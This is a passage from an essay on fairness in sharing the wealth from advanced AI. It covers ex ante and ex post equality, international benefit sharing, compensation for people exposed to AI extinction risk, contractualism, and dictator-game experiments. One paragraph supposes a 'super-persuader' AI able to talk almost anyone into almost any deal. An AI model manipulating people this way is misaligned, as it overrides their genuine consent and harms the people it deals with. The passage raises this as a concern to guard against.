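In *Equality of Opportunity*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon says a satisfactory answer to someone who objects to having less than others must establish three things. There must be a good justification for having institutions that produce such inequalities. The process that gave others the advantage must have been fair. And it must not be wrong that the person complaining lacked the qualifications or means to do better.

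Someone too poor to buy AI shares might object to the institutions that make others rich. Nozick would justify those institutions by appeal to property rights, so he would consider the process fair as long as nobody stole or cheated. Scanlon looks instead at what an institution achieves. The usual justification for letting patents and limited companies make some people rich is that they promote innovation or help the worse off. This may be a good reason to let founders make fortunes while AI still depends on their work, but it will be a poor one once AI does the work. However, Trammell and Patel warn that even then, taxing capital would discourage saving and slow growth.

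For Scanlon, whether a process is fair depends on what justifies the institution. If society allows companies because they promote economic development, it would be unfair to exclude people from forming or using them for reasons unrelated to that purpose. Limits on who can buy shares in private firms may protect small investors from losses they can't afford. But if the limits mainly keep the best investments for people who are already rich, the complaint that the process is unfair succeeds.

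A person's complaint is hardest to answer when it concerns her lack of means. Scanlon notes that Nozick rejected any strong requirement of equal opportunity. But the economist James Buchanan, whom many also consider a libertarian, thought that when there is only "one game in town", everyone must have a fair chance to play. He wanted good public education and limits on how much wealth people can pass to their children, even if they somewhat reduced liberty and efficiency. If AI makes skills worth less, a fair chance may also require giving poor children some capital.

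## Groups and the individuals inside them

A person without AI shares complains on her own behalf, but discussions of AI wealth are more often about groups, such as poor countries or workers. We learn very little from a claim that two groups have equal shares until we know who belongs to each.

Suppose Country A and Country B each have ten people. In each country, one person owns an AI company and has 500, while the other nine have nothing.

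| Grouping | Group | People | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By country | Country A | 10 | 50 |
| By country | Country B | 10 | 50 |
| By ownership | Owners | 2 | 500 |
| By ownership | Everyone else | 18 | 0 |

The two countries are perfectly equal, but the same twenty people are extremely unequal when grouped into owners and non-owners. Expected shares can hide this inequality too. Suppose the two companies are in a race, at even odds, that will give the winner's owner 1,000 and the other owner nothing. Each country of ten people then has an expected share of 50 per head. Afterwards one country will average 100 and the other nothing, so the countries are equal ex ante but not ex post. The eighteen people without a company get nothing whichever company wins.

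There are 92,378 ways to divide twenty people into two groups of ten. In 48,620 of them, each group contains one owner and the averages are equal. A random division would therefore produce equal averages more than half the time.

Group averages would be equal however people were divided into groups only if everyone had the same amount, because swapping two people with different amounts between groups would change the averages. Someone who wants equality between groups but not between individuals therefore has to explain why particular groups matter. Rawls does this when he compares representative people from different income classes. For countries, the explanation is often practical, since governments can sign treaties and collect taxes. That is a good reason to send money through governments, but it doesn't show that governments themselves have a claim to it.

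### Equal opportunity between groups and between people

Economists who study equality of opportunity face the same choice between comparing groups and comparing individuals. They divide the causes of success into *circumstances*, such as family background, for which a person isn't responsible, and *effort*, for which she is. People with the same circumstances form a *type*. The ex ante approach compares the opportunities of different types, whatever effort their members make, while the ex post approach compares individuals who made the same effort.

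Fleurbaey and Peragine state a principle for each approach. Under *ex post compensation*, narrowing the gap between people who made the same effort in different circumstances is an improvement. *Ex ante compensation* applies when one type has better circumstances than another and all its members also receive more resources. Making someone in the favoured type worse off and someone in the other type better off is then an improvement. Both principles seem to express the idea that circumstances shouldn't determine success, but no consistent ranking of arrangements can satisfy both.

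This example uses invented numbers to follow the steps of their proof. Suppose a person's outcome is her capital plus the product of her effort and talent, where low effort counts as 1 and high effort as 3. Talent is a circumstance, and the government distributes the capital. The arrows show a proposed change.

| Talent | Capital before the change | Outcome with low effort | Outcome with high effort |
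|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 120 → 121 | 160 |
| 23 | 103 | 126 | 172 → 171 |
| 40 | 60 | 100 | 180 → 181 |
| 43 | 63 | 106 → 105 | 192 |

The change takes one unit of capital from hard-working people with a talent of 23 and gives it to low-effort people with a talent of 20. It also takes one unit from low-effort people with a talent of 43 and gives it to hard-working people with a talent of 40. If all four groups are the same size, this costs the government nothing.

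Both transfers are improvements under ex ante compensation, because each goes from a type with more talent and capital to a type with less of both. They make things worse under ex post compensation, because they widen the gap in outcomes between people who make the same effort. The gap between people with talents of 20 and 43 grows from 14 to 16 among those who make little effort, and the gap between people with talents of 23 and 40 grows from 8 to 10 among those who work hard.

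The two principles are compatible as final goals, because if everyone who made the same effort had the same outcome, every type would also have the same opportunities. But they conflict over which partial reforms count as progress, and most real policies are partial reforms.

Fleurbaey and Peragine would prioritize ex post compensation because writers on equal opportunity usually mean that equal effort should lead to equal success. They suspect that ex ante compensation is misleading because people can so easily mistake it for that idea.

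One advantage of the ex ante approach is that it lets the government treat people from the same background alike. To equalise outcomes ex post between people with talents of 20 and 40, the government must give the less talented 20 units more capital if they make little effort and 60 more if they work hard. It therefore can't give the same capital to everyone with the same talent, which violates *liberal reward*, the principle that people in the same circumstances should receive equal transfers. Someone who thinks two founders with the same start in life should face the same tax rules, whatever they make of it, has a reason to prefer the ex ante approach.

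Matsui (2021), in *Separable utility and taste-independence*, finds a special case in which the conflict disappears. It requires, among other things, that two people who earn the same wage and face the same taxes are equally well off once each has chosen her hours, even if one dislikes work far more. Matsui concedes that this doesn't suit people whose illness or disability makes work unusually hard for them. Ramos and Van de gaer (2020), in *Is Inequality of Opportunity Robust to the Measurement Approach?*, used data from most European countries for 2005 and 2011 and found that the choice of approach substantially changed how countries ranked on inequality of opportunity.

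Results under the ex ante approach also depend on which circumstances researchers record. If they know only people's nationality and measure a type's opportunities by its average outcome, they will conclude that people in Country A and Country B have equal opportunities. Fleurbaey and Peragine count luck as a circumstance, so they would put the owners in a separate type, but that requires data on who owns what.

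### One person under several descriptions

We can also read a national average as one person's expected share. If all we know about Clara is that she lives in Country A, she has a one-in-ten chance of being the owner, so her expected share is 1/10 × 500 + 9/10 × 0 = 50. If we then learn that she is a nurse who owns no company, her expected share falls to 0, even though only our description of her has changed.

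The philosopher Anna Mahtani's *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017) raised this problem for the principle of that name. Her later paper, *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle*, traces the problem to an observation by the logician Gottlob Frege. The ancient Greeks called a bright object in the evening sky Hesperus and one in the morning sky Phosphorus, without knowing that both were the planet Venus. They could therefore believe something about Hesperus that they didn't believe about Phosphorus. Similarly, the probability someone assigns to a claim about a person can depend on which name is used for that person, and so the person's expected share can too.

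The table shows what this does to Fair Lottery.

| Description | State 1 | State 2 | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| The owner of the winning firm | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The owner of the losing firm | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we describe the two people as winner and loser, Fair Lottery has the same expected shares as Fixed Winner. Renaming can also make unequal expected shares equal. Suppose Ada is certain to get the 100, but someone tosses a coin out of sight and calls Ada "Frances" and Ben "George" if it lands heads, and the other way round if it lands tails. Frances and George then each have an expected share of 50. Since anyone can equalize expected shares by choosing suitable names, the problem affects ex ante fairness as well as the Pareto principle.

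People can give a proper name to anyone they can describe, including whoever owns the winning firm, so it is hard to dismiss the other names as contrived while treating "Ada" and "Ben" as real. *Frege's Puzzle* also describes a case in which someone who has seen the coin shows the judge photographs of Frances and tells her about Frances's life. The judge might then know Frances much better than Ada, and "Ada" would start to seem like the contrived name. Mahtani concludes that picking one set of names as the right one is a moral choice, which a principle about each person's prospects was supposed to avoid.

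We have a good reason to use ordinary names, at least for Ada and Ben. Before the race ends, Ada knows that she is Ada but not whether she is the winner, so only her prospects as Ada can help her decide whether to share. This reason doesn't settle every case. In Mahtani's example of a doctor with one dose of medicine, the first patient to arrive may know both her name and that she came first, so that only the doctor doesn't know that the two descriptions fit the same person.

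Another reply is to let the principle favour an arrangement if everyone has better prospects under at least one set of names. That would make the principle far too strong. If Ada gets everything, Frances and George each expect 50, so this would count as better for everyone than a guaranteed 49 each. There are nearly always names like these under which everyone expects an equal share of the total, so in practice the principle would favour whichever arrangement has the larger total, as utilitarianism does.

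In *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, Bovens (2024) objects that Mahtani's own solution is too demanding because it requires better prospects under every set of names. Suppose half a dose would do each of two patients almost no good, so a coin toss for the whole dose gives both of them much better prospects. If we call the winner of the toss Ms Lucky and the loser Ms Unlucky, Ms Unlucky would do slightly better with half a dose. Mahtani's revised principle therefore no longer supports the toss, even though a lottery seems clearly right in this case.

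In *Replies to commentators* (2024), Mahtani agrees that the revised principle settles fewer cases than people expect, but she thinks the old one is incoherent and so cannot be restored. Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk defend the old principle in *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025). Their solution to the puzzle is similar to a standard one for a related puzzle in the logic of knowledge, and they argue that the puzzle would do limited damage to welfare economics even if it remained unsolved.

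The revised principle still applies when everyone is in the same position. If the prize in Shared Fate were 110 each, Ada and Ben would both expect 55 under any names, which is better than a guaranteed 50. But the revised principle no longer supports one objection to Fleurbaey's ex post criterion, that the criterion can forbid Ada a favourable gamble because of how well off Ben is. In that example, Ada would have 101 or 1 instead of a certain 50, while Ben had 50 whatever she did. "The person who is Ben in State 1 and Ada in State 2" expects 25.5 if Ada gambles and 50 if she doesn't, so the revised principle doesn't favour the gamble, though many people will still feel that Ada's risk is her own business.

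An ex post judge who compares individuals avoids this problem because she can score the outcome in each state without deciding what to call anyone. If Ada turns out to be the winner, "Ada" and "the winner" refer to the same person, who has 100. If the judge compares national averages instead, her conclusions still depend on how people are grouped, as they did for Country A and Country B.

### Sharing between countries

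Mahtani (2024), in *Names that contain multitudes*, advises policymakers to ask how they are describing the people a decision affects, and whether describing them differently would change the decision. In discussions of sharing AI's gains internationally, people are usually described by country.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), defines benefit sharing as efforts to widen and speed up international access to AI's "economic or broader societal benefits". It can take three forms. Leading AI countries and companies can share what others need to develop AI, such as computing power, data and skilled people. They can share access to finished systems through apps, programming interfaces or openly available models. Or they can share money, such as part of a company's profits or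 a government's tax revenue.

Dennis and colleagues also distinguish three motives. The first is to speed up growth and development in low- and middle-income countries. The second is *technological self-determination*, the ability of countries to shape AI themselves instead of depending on foreign systems. The third is geopolitical, since a leading AI state may offer benefits to win allies and customers or to persuade other governments to follow safety rules.

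These motives imply different tests of success. A government that wants self-determination may be satisfied with its own data centre even if its citizens are no richer, and a donor with geopolitical aims may be satisfied once the other government has signed an agreement. Only someone who cares about people's living standards needs to find out what happened to individuals.

The economic motive reflects worries that the gains will go mainly to people in richer countries and that they will go to owners of capital instead of workers. A transfer between countries directly addresses only the first worry, and it may make the second problem worse if capital owners in the receiving country capture the money.

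Dennis and colleagues discuss several other difficulties. Market forces may spread the benefits without any special effort, while leading states may be unwilling to share valuable resources. Sharing may also spread dangerous capabilities or help powerful countries pressure weaker ones. Dennis and colleagues suggest starting with low-risk options, such as basic digital infrastructure and AI applications for development.

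*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, December 2025) defines benefit-sharing as the "fair distribution of and access to AI's opportunities and gains" under safe conditions. The framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also sets out what states in the Global Majority, meaning most of the world outside the rich West, would need to have in place to be ready. Readiness is a sensible condition for receiving advanced technology, but people whose government isn't ready may lose out through no fault of their own.

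"Fair distribution" can mean fairness between states or between people, and a split that is equal between states can be very unequal between people. If the 193 members of the United Nations divided $1 trillion equally, each would get about $5.2 billion. That is less than $4 for each person in India and roughly half a million dollars for each person in Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 inhabitants. Dividing the money in proportion to population would remove this inequality between countries, but not the inequality within them.

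### From a national share to a person

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that every individual, not only some nations or organisations, has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. People can have this claim even if they contributed nothing to the technology, and an opportunity to benefit isn't enough to satisfy it. States can help satisfy it by providing services, but on this view a payment to a state is only a means of benefiting individuals.

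Suppose an international fund pays 500 to each of two countries, and each country has ten people who start with nothing. One government gives everybody 50. The other spends the money on a company owned by a minister's cousin, who ends up with all 500. The national shares and the averages are equal, but the lowest individual share is 50 in the first country and 0 in the second. Even if we value each person's amount by its square root, which gives some credit for the cousin's gain, the second country's outcome is only as good as giving everybody 5.

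A rule meant to reach individuals therefore can't rely on the national average. It could require a minimum for each person, or limit how many people may fall below some level. It would also have to specify whether it guarantees people a chance or a result. If the second government had raffled the 500 among its citizens, each would have had an expected share of 50, but nine of them would still have ended up with nothing. The raffle gives everyone an equal opportunity to benefit, so an ex ante egalitarian could accept it, but it doesn't meet Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's standard.

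Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's standard also doesn't require equal shares. If nine people got 5 each and the tenth got 455, the standard would be met, because everyone would have benefited materially. One of their arguments appeals to human rights, and they accept that it loses force once people's basic needs are met. Justifying more than a minimum therefore requires a further argument.

The rule also needs a baseline. If a government pays each citizen 50 from the fund but cuts her other benefits by 40, she is only 10 better off. To detect this, the fund's administrators would have to compare what people have with what they would probably have had without the payment. They would also need reliable data on individuals, including people who have no bank account or identity papers.

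Some benefits can reach people without passing through a government. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern three-point seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. A free AI service could spread similarly, but they also report that two billion people lack internet access. Offering everyone in a country free access could therefore formally satisfy a rule about opportunities while leaving out many of its poorest people.

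Cash can reach people who couldn't use an AI system, but a government may refuse to let a foreign fund pay its citizens directly. If the fund pays the government instead and finds that citizens haven't received the money, it can withhold the next payment. That may deter some governments, but it also takes money from the people the fund was supposed to help. It might work better to agree in advance that the fund will switch to another channel, such as local clinics or direct payments, if a government fails to pass the money on. The government would have to accept this before receiving anything, and Dennis and colleagues' concern about coercion would then apply to the terms of that agreement.

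## Compensation for people exposed to AI risk

People who did nothing to build advanced AI may have a claim to some of its gains because they share its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a superintelligent system destroys humanity, she will die along with the engineers who built it.

The argument for compensation starts from the premise that the transition to superintelligence carries some risk of human extinction. Everyone bears this risk, including people who take no part in developing it and never agreed to it. The moral premise is that fairness requires developers to give the people they put at risk a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well. The conclusion is that everyone alive at the transition should get some share.

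Bostrom and colleagues address the moral premise to anyone who already cares about fairness, and don't defend it. If the girl's claim is only to compensation, a payment that exactly offsets her expected loss satisfies it. Her prospects are then as good as they would have been without AI, and the developers can keep the rest of the gains. The benefits may also reach people in forms other than money. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could free people from ageing, so a man of 85 might gain far more than he loses from a project with a 1% risk of killing him, and nobody would owe him a payment. The girl has many more years to lose and needs a cure less urgently.

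They generalise the argument into a *Risk Compensation Principle*: when some people put others at risk, policymakers should consider compensating those at risk for the expected harm, instead of waiting to see whether it happens. This matters most when nobody could fully compensate the victims afterwards, because they would be dead or the person responsible couldn't afford it.

The principle must not discourage useful risk-taking. Suppose a project would earn its developer 5, impose an expected harm of 10 on some people, and bring benefits worth 30 to others. The project does more good than harm, but a developer who had to pay for the harm and earned nothing from the benefits to others would lose 5 and drop it. The developer would go ahead if it didn't have to pay for the harm. A government could make the project worthwhile for the developer by taxing the people who benefit and using the money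 to compensate the people at risk.

### The price of a 1% risk

Suppose someone has a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units, and each unit matters equally to her however many she has. Her expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. If she receives a payment x only when the loss doesn't happen, it must satisfy 0.99x = 10, so x is about 10.1. For a probability p of losing L, the formula is

x = pL / (1 − p)

This payment makes her prospect as good as it was without the risk. But if she suffers the loss, she is down 1,000 and receives nothing.

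Suppose a million people each face this risk separately, so that about 10,000 of them will suffer the loss. The table shows three compensation schemes, each costing about 10 million units.

| Who gets the money | Change for someone unharmed | Change for someone harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in advance | +10 | −990 |
| Only people who escape harm | +10.1 | −1,000 |
| Only people who suffer harm | 0 | 0 |

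Everyone's expected change is zero in all three cases, so a judge who looks only at expected shares has no reason to prefer one to another. A judge who looks at outcomes will prefer to pay the people who suffer harm, since that leaves everyone where they started.

People can't be compensated after extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or receive anything. They could instead be paid in advance or if things go well, and Bostrom and colleagues propose the second option. An advance payment would give people something even if the catastrophe followed, but most of the wealth from advanced AI doesn't exist yet. A company could give people shares now, although those who need money might sell them cheaply.

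Some risks are too large for any payment to offset. Suppose the girl's life would be worth 1,000 units without AI, and no amount of wealth could make it worth more than 1,200. If the risk of losing everything is p, the most she can expect is 1,200(1 − p), which falls below 1,000 once p exceeds one in six. Someone who believes that AI could greatly extend her life would set the ceiling higher and accept a larger risk. People who disagree about how good a future with AI could be will therefore disagree about which risks a payment can offset.

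### Whose complaint counts

In Scanlon's *contractualism*, an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can object to a principle only because of how it affects her, and people with small complaints can't add them together. Her objection fails if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, gives the example of killing Bob to spare ten million people a slight discomfort, which is wrong because none of them has a complaint nearly as strong as Bob's.

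Contractualists disagree about how to assess principles that expose people to a risk of harm rather than certain harm. Ex ante contractualists discount each person's complaint by the probability that she will suffer the harm. Ex post contractualists count the harm in full if somebody will foreseeably suffer it, even if nobody knows who.

The philosopher Sophia Reibetanz defended the ex post view in 1998 with a case discussed in Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019). A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains an unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. Only one villager can remove the mine, and she will catch pneumonia if she does. The explosion would be ten times as bad for its victim as the pneumonia would be for her. Each labourer has a 1% chance of injury, so his complaint, discounted by that chance, is only a tenth as strong as hers,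 and the ex ante view does not require her to remove the mine. Reibetanz objects that we already know one labourer will suffer the full harm, and that not knowing which one is no reason to discount it.

Scanlon also began as an ex post contractualist. He worried about a rule that would let doctors force a few people, chosen at random, to undergo painful and dangerous experiments. Everyone might have better prospects under this rule because of the medical advances, so an ex ante contractualist seems bound to accept it. One reply, drawing on a distinction by the philosopher Rahul Kumar, is that people can reject some kinds of treatment for reasons that don't depend on how much harm they expect.

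The ex post view seems to forbid too much, including air travel. If planes fly, falling debris will eventually injure somebody on the ground, and no passenger would lose as much by staying at home. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that the ex ante view permits too much, because people who judge by their prospects will usually choose whatever produces the most total well-being, which is the kind of reasoning contractualists wanted to limit. She concludes that any workable rule about risk must sometimes let small benefits to many people outweigh a risk of serious harm to one.

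James Lenman, in *Contractualism and risk imposition* (2008), sees more promise in contractualism. He thinks it may explain why we can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on us directly. But he finds it hard to say what "directly" means without assuming that intending a harm is morally different from foreseeing it. AI developers would need a similar distinction to claim that they only expose people to risk, rather than harm them directly.

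Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with a case about vaccines, which Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) describes and criticises. A virus will kill a million children without a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but paralyse one of each child's legs. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10 and life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, the risky vaccine is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 to each child, compared with 8 for the other. Someone who cared about only one child would choose the risky vaccine, whichever child it was. Frick argues that we can therefore justify it to all of them, including the thousand or so who will die. An ex post contractualist seems to have to choose the paralysing vaccine. In 2013 Scanlon moved to the ex ante view and credited Frick's work.

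Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would resist Frick's argument for the same reason they thought Teresa should give Adam and Bill the equal medicine. But the vaccine case is harder for them, because a judge would have to dislike inequality very strongly to paralyse a million children for the sake of a thousand.

How strongly ex post contractualists object to a risk from AI can depend on whether people would be harmed separately or all together. Suppose each of 8 billion people has a separate 1% chance of dying because of AI. About 80 million people will die, and ex post contractualists will count each of their complaints in full. If there is instead a 1% chance that everyone dies, the expected number of deaths is also 80 million, but probably no one will die. Endörfer thinks that ex post contractualists may discount a harm unless it is close to certain that someone will suffer it, so they could object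 less to the risk of extinction than to the separate deaths. That ranking seems backwards, since extinction would also prevent later generations from existing. Ex ante contractualists treat the two cases alike because each person's risk is 1% in both.

### Victims nobody can name

Frick's view gives priority to people we can identify. Suppose a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could pay for safety improvements that reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, because he faces certain death while each of the others would gain only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk.

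One objection is that the future victims will die, just as Jones would have, and there will probably be more of them. Frick replies that no miner's claim becomes stronger because 99 others face the same risk. If we had to choose between Jones and one miner who wanted a slightly safer workplace, we would save Jones. Frick thinks ex post contractualists who count the expected deaths in full are adding up small risks to different people across different possible worlds.

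Rüger answers that this kind of addition is less objectionable than adding up headaches, because one person suffers the whole harm. He also calculates that the chance of at least two deaths is only about 60%, so an ex post contractualist who takes the odds into account might rescue Jones too. Frick admits that his view goes too far if there are 1,000 other miners and 20 expected deaths, and in that case he would appeal to a separate concern for people's general well-being. Rüger finds this ad hoc and points out that ex post contractualists could do the same.

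AI policy will often need Frick's exception. A government might have to choose between paying to treat a few people already injured by an AI system and funding research that slightly reduces everyone's risk of death. With billions of people at risk, even a tiny reduction could save many more lives than the treatment.

Rüger's other main objection is that the ex ante view gives ignorance too much importance. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of which has weak glass. He will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with disfigurements that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism implies that we should spare her. If the boxes are opaque, the expected value of each hostage's life is about 9.62 if he shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots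 at the others, so the ex ante view implies that we should let the person in the weak box die. Rüger doesn't see why it should matter whether the glass is clear or opaque. The description problem arises here too, because the same person has different prospects when described as "Zeta" and as "the person in the weak box".

### What one can tell the losers

Spiekermann (2022), in *Good reasons for losers*, agrees with Frick that the losers shouldn't have an automatic veto, but thinks they deserve a good explanation afterwards. After a fair coin toss, we can truthfully tell the loser, "you could easily have won." We can't always say this, even when the chances were equal. Suppose we give a good to whichever of two 50-year-olds drew the lower number decades ago, in a lottery for university places. With a lower number, the loser would have gone to a different university, made different friends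 and become a rather different person, so it is not much comfort to hear that this other person would have won.

Spiekermann discusses a vaccine that is certain to fail for 1,000 children because of their genes, when there is no time to find out which children they are. Frick considers this as acceptable as a vaccine that fails at random, since we know the same about each child's chances in both cases. Spiekermann disagrees, because these children never had a chance to benefit. If they survived in chronic pain, we couldn't truthfully tell them that things might easily have gone the other way. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* also gives weight to this difference, and proposes discounting complaints by objective risk instead of by risk estimated from what people know.

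Discounting complaints by objective risk would be difficult with AI. When developers say a system has a 1% chance of being catastrophic, they may only be describing their ignorance, because the system's design may already determine whether it is safe. If the design is fatal, everyone at risk has a complaint at nearly full strength, but nobody can know this in time to set the right payment.

Spiekermann's test is easier to apply to people who lose out economically. An engineer whose start-up failed might easily have joined one that succeeded. The girl in Azerbaijan could not easily have founded an AI company, and an illustrator may have trained in the work that AI was always going to do best. The fact that nobody knew who would win doesn't answer either of their complaints. Even if someone who lost could easily have won, the winners still have all the money when they could share some of it.

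### Paying for exposure or for harm

Fried separates the question of whether people may run a risk from that of what they owe its victims. Endörfer takes up the second question with the case of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from a plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury over a lifetime. For about $5 million, airlines could pay either 50 cents to everyone at risk or $500,000 to each of the roughly ten people who get hurt.

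Endörfer thinks it would be callous to give Jeb 50 cents and say nobody owes him anything more. But if people are indifferent to risk, an ex ante contractualist can't object to the 50 cents. If the airlines raise it to a dollar, the contractualist has to prefer this smaller, certain payment to a larger, uncertain one.

An ex ante contractualist can reply that most people dislike risk. Suppose the injury is as bad for Jeb as losing $500,000 out of $600,000, and his utility is the square root of his wealth. He would then want about 71 cents to bear the risk uninsured, while insuring him costs only 50 cents. So insurance gives everyone better prospects for the same money. Endörfer answers that the airlines could offer more. At 75 cents, everyone like Jeb would prefer the cash, and after the accident he would have no further claim. The ex ante view can explain why insurance is usually the better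 scheme, but not why Jeb should still get help if he has taken the cash. A uniform payment would also be too small for people who are unusually afraid of risk. Scharding (2021) similarly argues in *Contractualism and risk preferences* that some people could reasonably reject the risk thresholds of ex ante contractualists.

Paying victims in full also makes the ex post view less restrictive. Once the airlines have fully compensated Jeb, he no longer has a stronger complaint than the passengers would have if nobody could fly. But if debris kills people, no payment can remove their complaint, and Endörfer accepts that planes perhaps shouldn't fly over their homes. He makes an exception when a ban would lead to more deaths, as it might if ambulances had to obey the speed limit. By this reasoning, developers might be allowed to release an AI system that foreseeably kills some people if it cures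 many more, but not if it only makes the others richer.

On the ex ante view, money should go to everyone at risk, in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, either in advance or when AI succeeds. Most recipients will never be harmed, and each may get very little. On the ex post view, fewer people should get much larger sums after they have been harmed, so somebody has to make sure the money will be available. Suikkanen proposes a compromise in which people can object both to the harm they suffer and to the risks they have to live with. This suggests paying something to everyone at risk and much more to the victims.

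A dividend for everyone from AI profits would resemble ex ante compensation, and a fund for people injured by AI systems would be ex post compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks to vaccine-injury programmes and the conventions on nuclear accidents for models of such a fund. In one of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives a patient harmful advice, it is unclear whether the American developer is liable, but a pooled fund could pay the patient without settling that question. Tran warns, however, that a catastrophe could exceed any single country's ability to provide a remedy, and money promised to the victims would then be worth little.

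### Payment without consent

Compensation can make a risk worth taking for someone, but she may still object that nobody asked her. Endörfer imagines a man who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aims it at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger and offers to pay for any injury. This is wrong even if he pays in full. Otherwise compensation would become "nothing but a price attached to the pursuit of one's own ends", a phrase Endörfer quotes from the philosopher Peter Railton.

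Requiring everybody's consent would go too far in the other direction. Any one of 8 billion people could then block a system that might save millions of lives, or demand an enormous sum for agreeing. Most people accept that a government may impose some risks on citizens who object, for instance by building roads, if the risks are reasonably low and the citizens have a say in choosing the government. The girl in Azerbaijan has no say over an American company or the government that regulates it. A payment doesn't give her one, and the company can't treat her silence as agreement to a price it set itself.

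Actual consent may also become less reliable. Bostrom and colleagues worry about a "super-persuader", an AI system that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser, or if an AI guardian had approved the deal on her behalf. This could protect someone selling her shares or giving up a claim to compensation. It would do less for someone facing a risk of extinction, because refusing the deal would not remove her from danger.

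## What people judge fair in experiments and surveys

People who consent to a fair gamble may still object to its result. Economists have studied this in lab experiments by letting people divide money and lottery tickets, both before and after they learn something about the outcome. Pollsters have asked Americans whether the public should own part of AI companies.

### Giving chances and giving amounts

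Someone who would share money with a stranger might not share a chance of winning it. Brock, Lange and Ozbay tested this in *Dictating the Risk* (2012), using versions of the *dictator game*, in which one person decides how much to give to another who has no say. They recruited 152 undergraduates at the University of Maryland and made 76 of them dictators. Each dictator divided 100 tokens in several tasks, and a computer picked one task at random to pay out. The table shows the five tasks in which dictators could make the recipient better off.

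| What each token gave the recipient | What the dictator kept | Average tokens given | Gave nothing | Gave exactly half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | Cash | 21.1 | 50% | 22% |
| A 1% chance of $10 | Cash | 15.6 | 49% | 12% |
| A 2% chance of $5 | Cash | 15.4 | 39% | 12% |
| A 1% chance of $10 | The remaining chances in the same lottery | 18.2 | 57% | 16% |
| A 1% chance of $10 | Chances in a separate lottery | 16.3 | 54% | 16% |

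In the fourth task, the dictator in effect chooses between Fixed Winner and Fair Lottery, with herself as one of the two people. Whatever she does, one person gets $10 and the other gets nothing. If she judged only by outcomes and had even a slight preference for winning, she would keep every token. But 43% of dictators gave some away, and the average gift wasn't significantly smaller than in the ordinary cash game. Equal chances therefore seem to matter to some people even when the outcome is bound to be unequal. The other 57% may have been selfish, since half the dictators gave nothing even when they could give cash.

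Dictators who kept cash gave about a quarter less when the recipient got only a chance of winning money. If they had cared only about expected amounts, they would have given the same number of tokens in all five tasks. Brock and colleagues concluded that neither ex ante nor ex post fairness explains the results by itself, and that people probably combine the two.

Krawczyk and Le Lec (2016), in a comment on *Dictating the Risk*, accept that outcomes alone can't explain the results but think the evidence against a purely ex ante explanation is weak. Giving did not differ significantly between the most relevant tasks, and Brock and colleagues had assumed that people are indifferent to risk. If a 20% chance of $10 is worth less to the recipient than $2, a dictator may give less because her tokens do less good, even if she cares only about prospects. A lottery also makes it easier to be mean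 unnoticed, because a recipient who wins nothing can't tell how much the dictator gave.

In a similar experiment that Krawczyk and Le Lec ran in 2010, a significant proportion of subjects also gave away chances in a lottery that only one person could win. That part of the finding looks fairly solid, but later work has not made the smaller gifts easier to interpret. Freundt and Lange (2017) also warn that risk aversion may strongly affect how much people give. Beaud, Lefebvre and Rosaz (2023), in *Other-Regarding Preferences and Giving Decision in a Risky Environment*, show that dictators who look only at outcomes should generally change their gifts when the recipient faces a risk, but their proof, too, assumes indifference to risk.

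### Sharing after people have taken risks

In *Just Luck*, Cappelen, Konow and colleagues (2013) let people redistribute earnings after some of them had taken risks and the results were known. Some participants had their own money at stake, while others decided as impartial spectators. Many considered only the opportunities people had beforehand, but most favoured some redistribution afterwards. Both groups showed the same pattern, so self-interest probably doesn't explain it.

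Many participants also treated inequality due to luck differently from inequality due to choice. Fleurbaey's policy of having investors, but not savers, pool their results makes the same distinction. It seems closer to what many people consider fair than either leaving the results of every gamble unchanged or equalising everyone's earnings.

### Changing the allocation after news arrives

Andreoni and colleagues recruited 702 subjects at the University of California, San Diego, to divide lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families. The subjects had nothing to gain from the division themselves. They saw photographs of similar households but didn't know which two would receive the tickets, so they had no reason to favour either.

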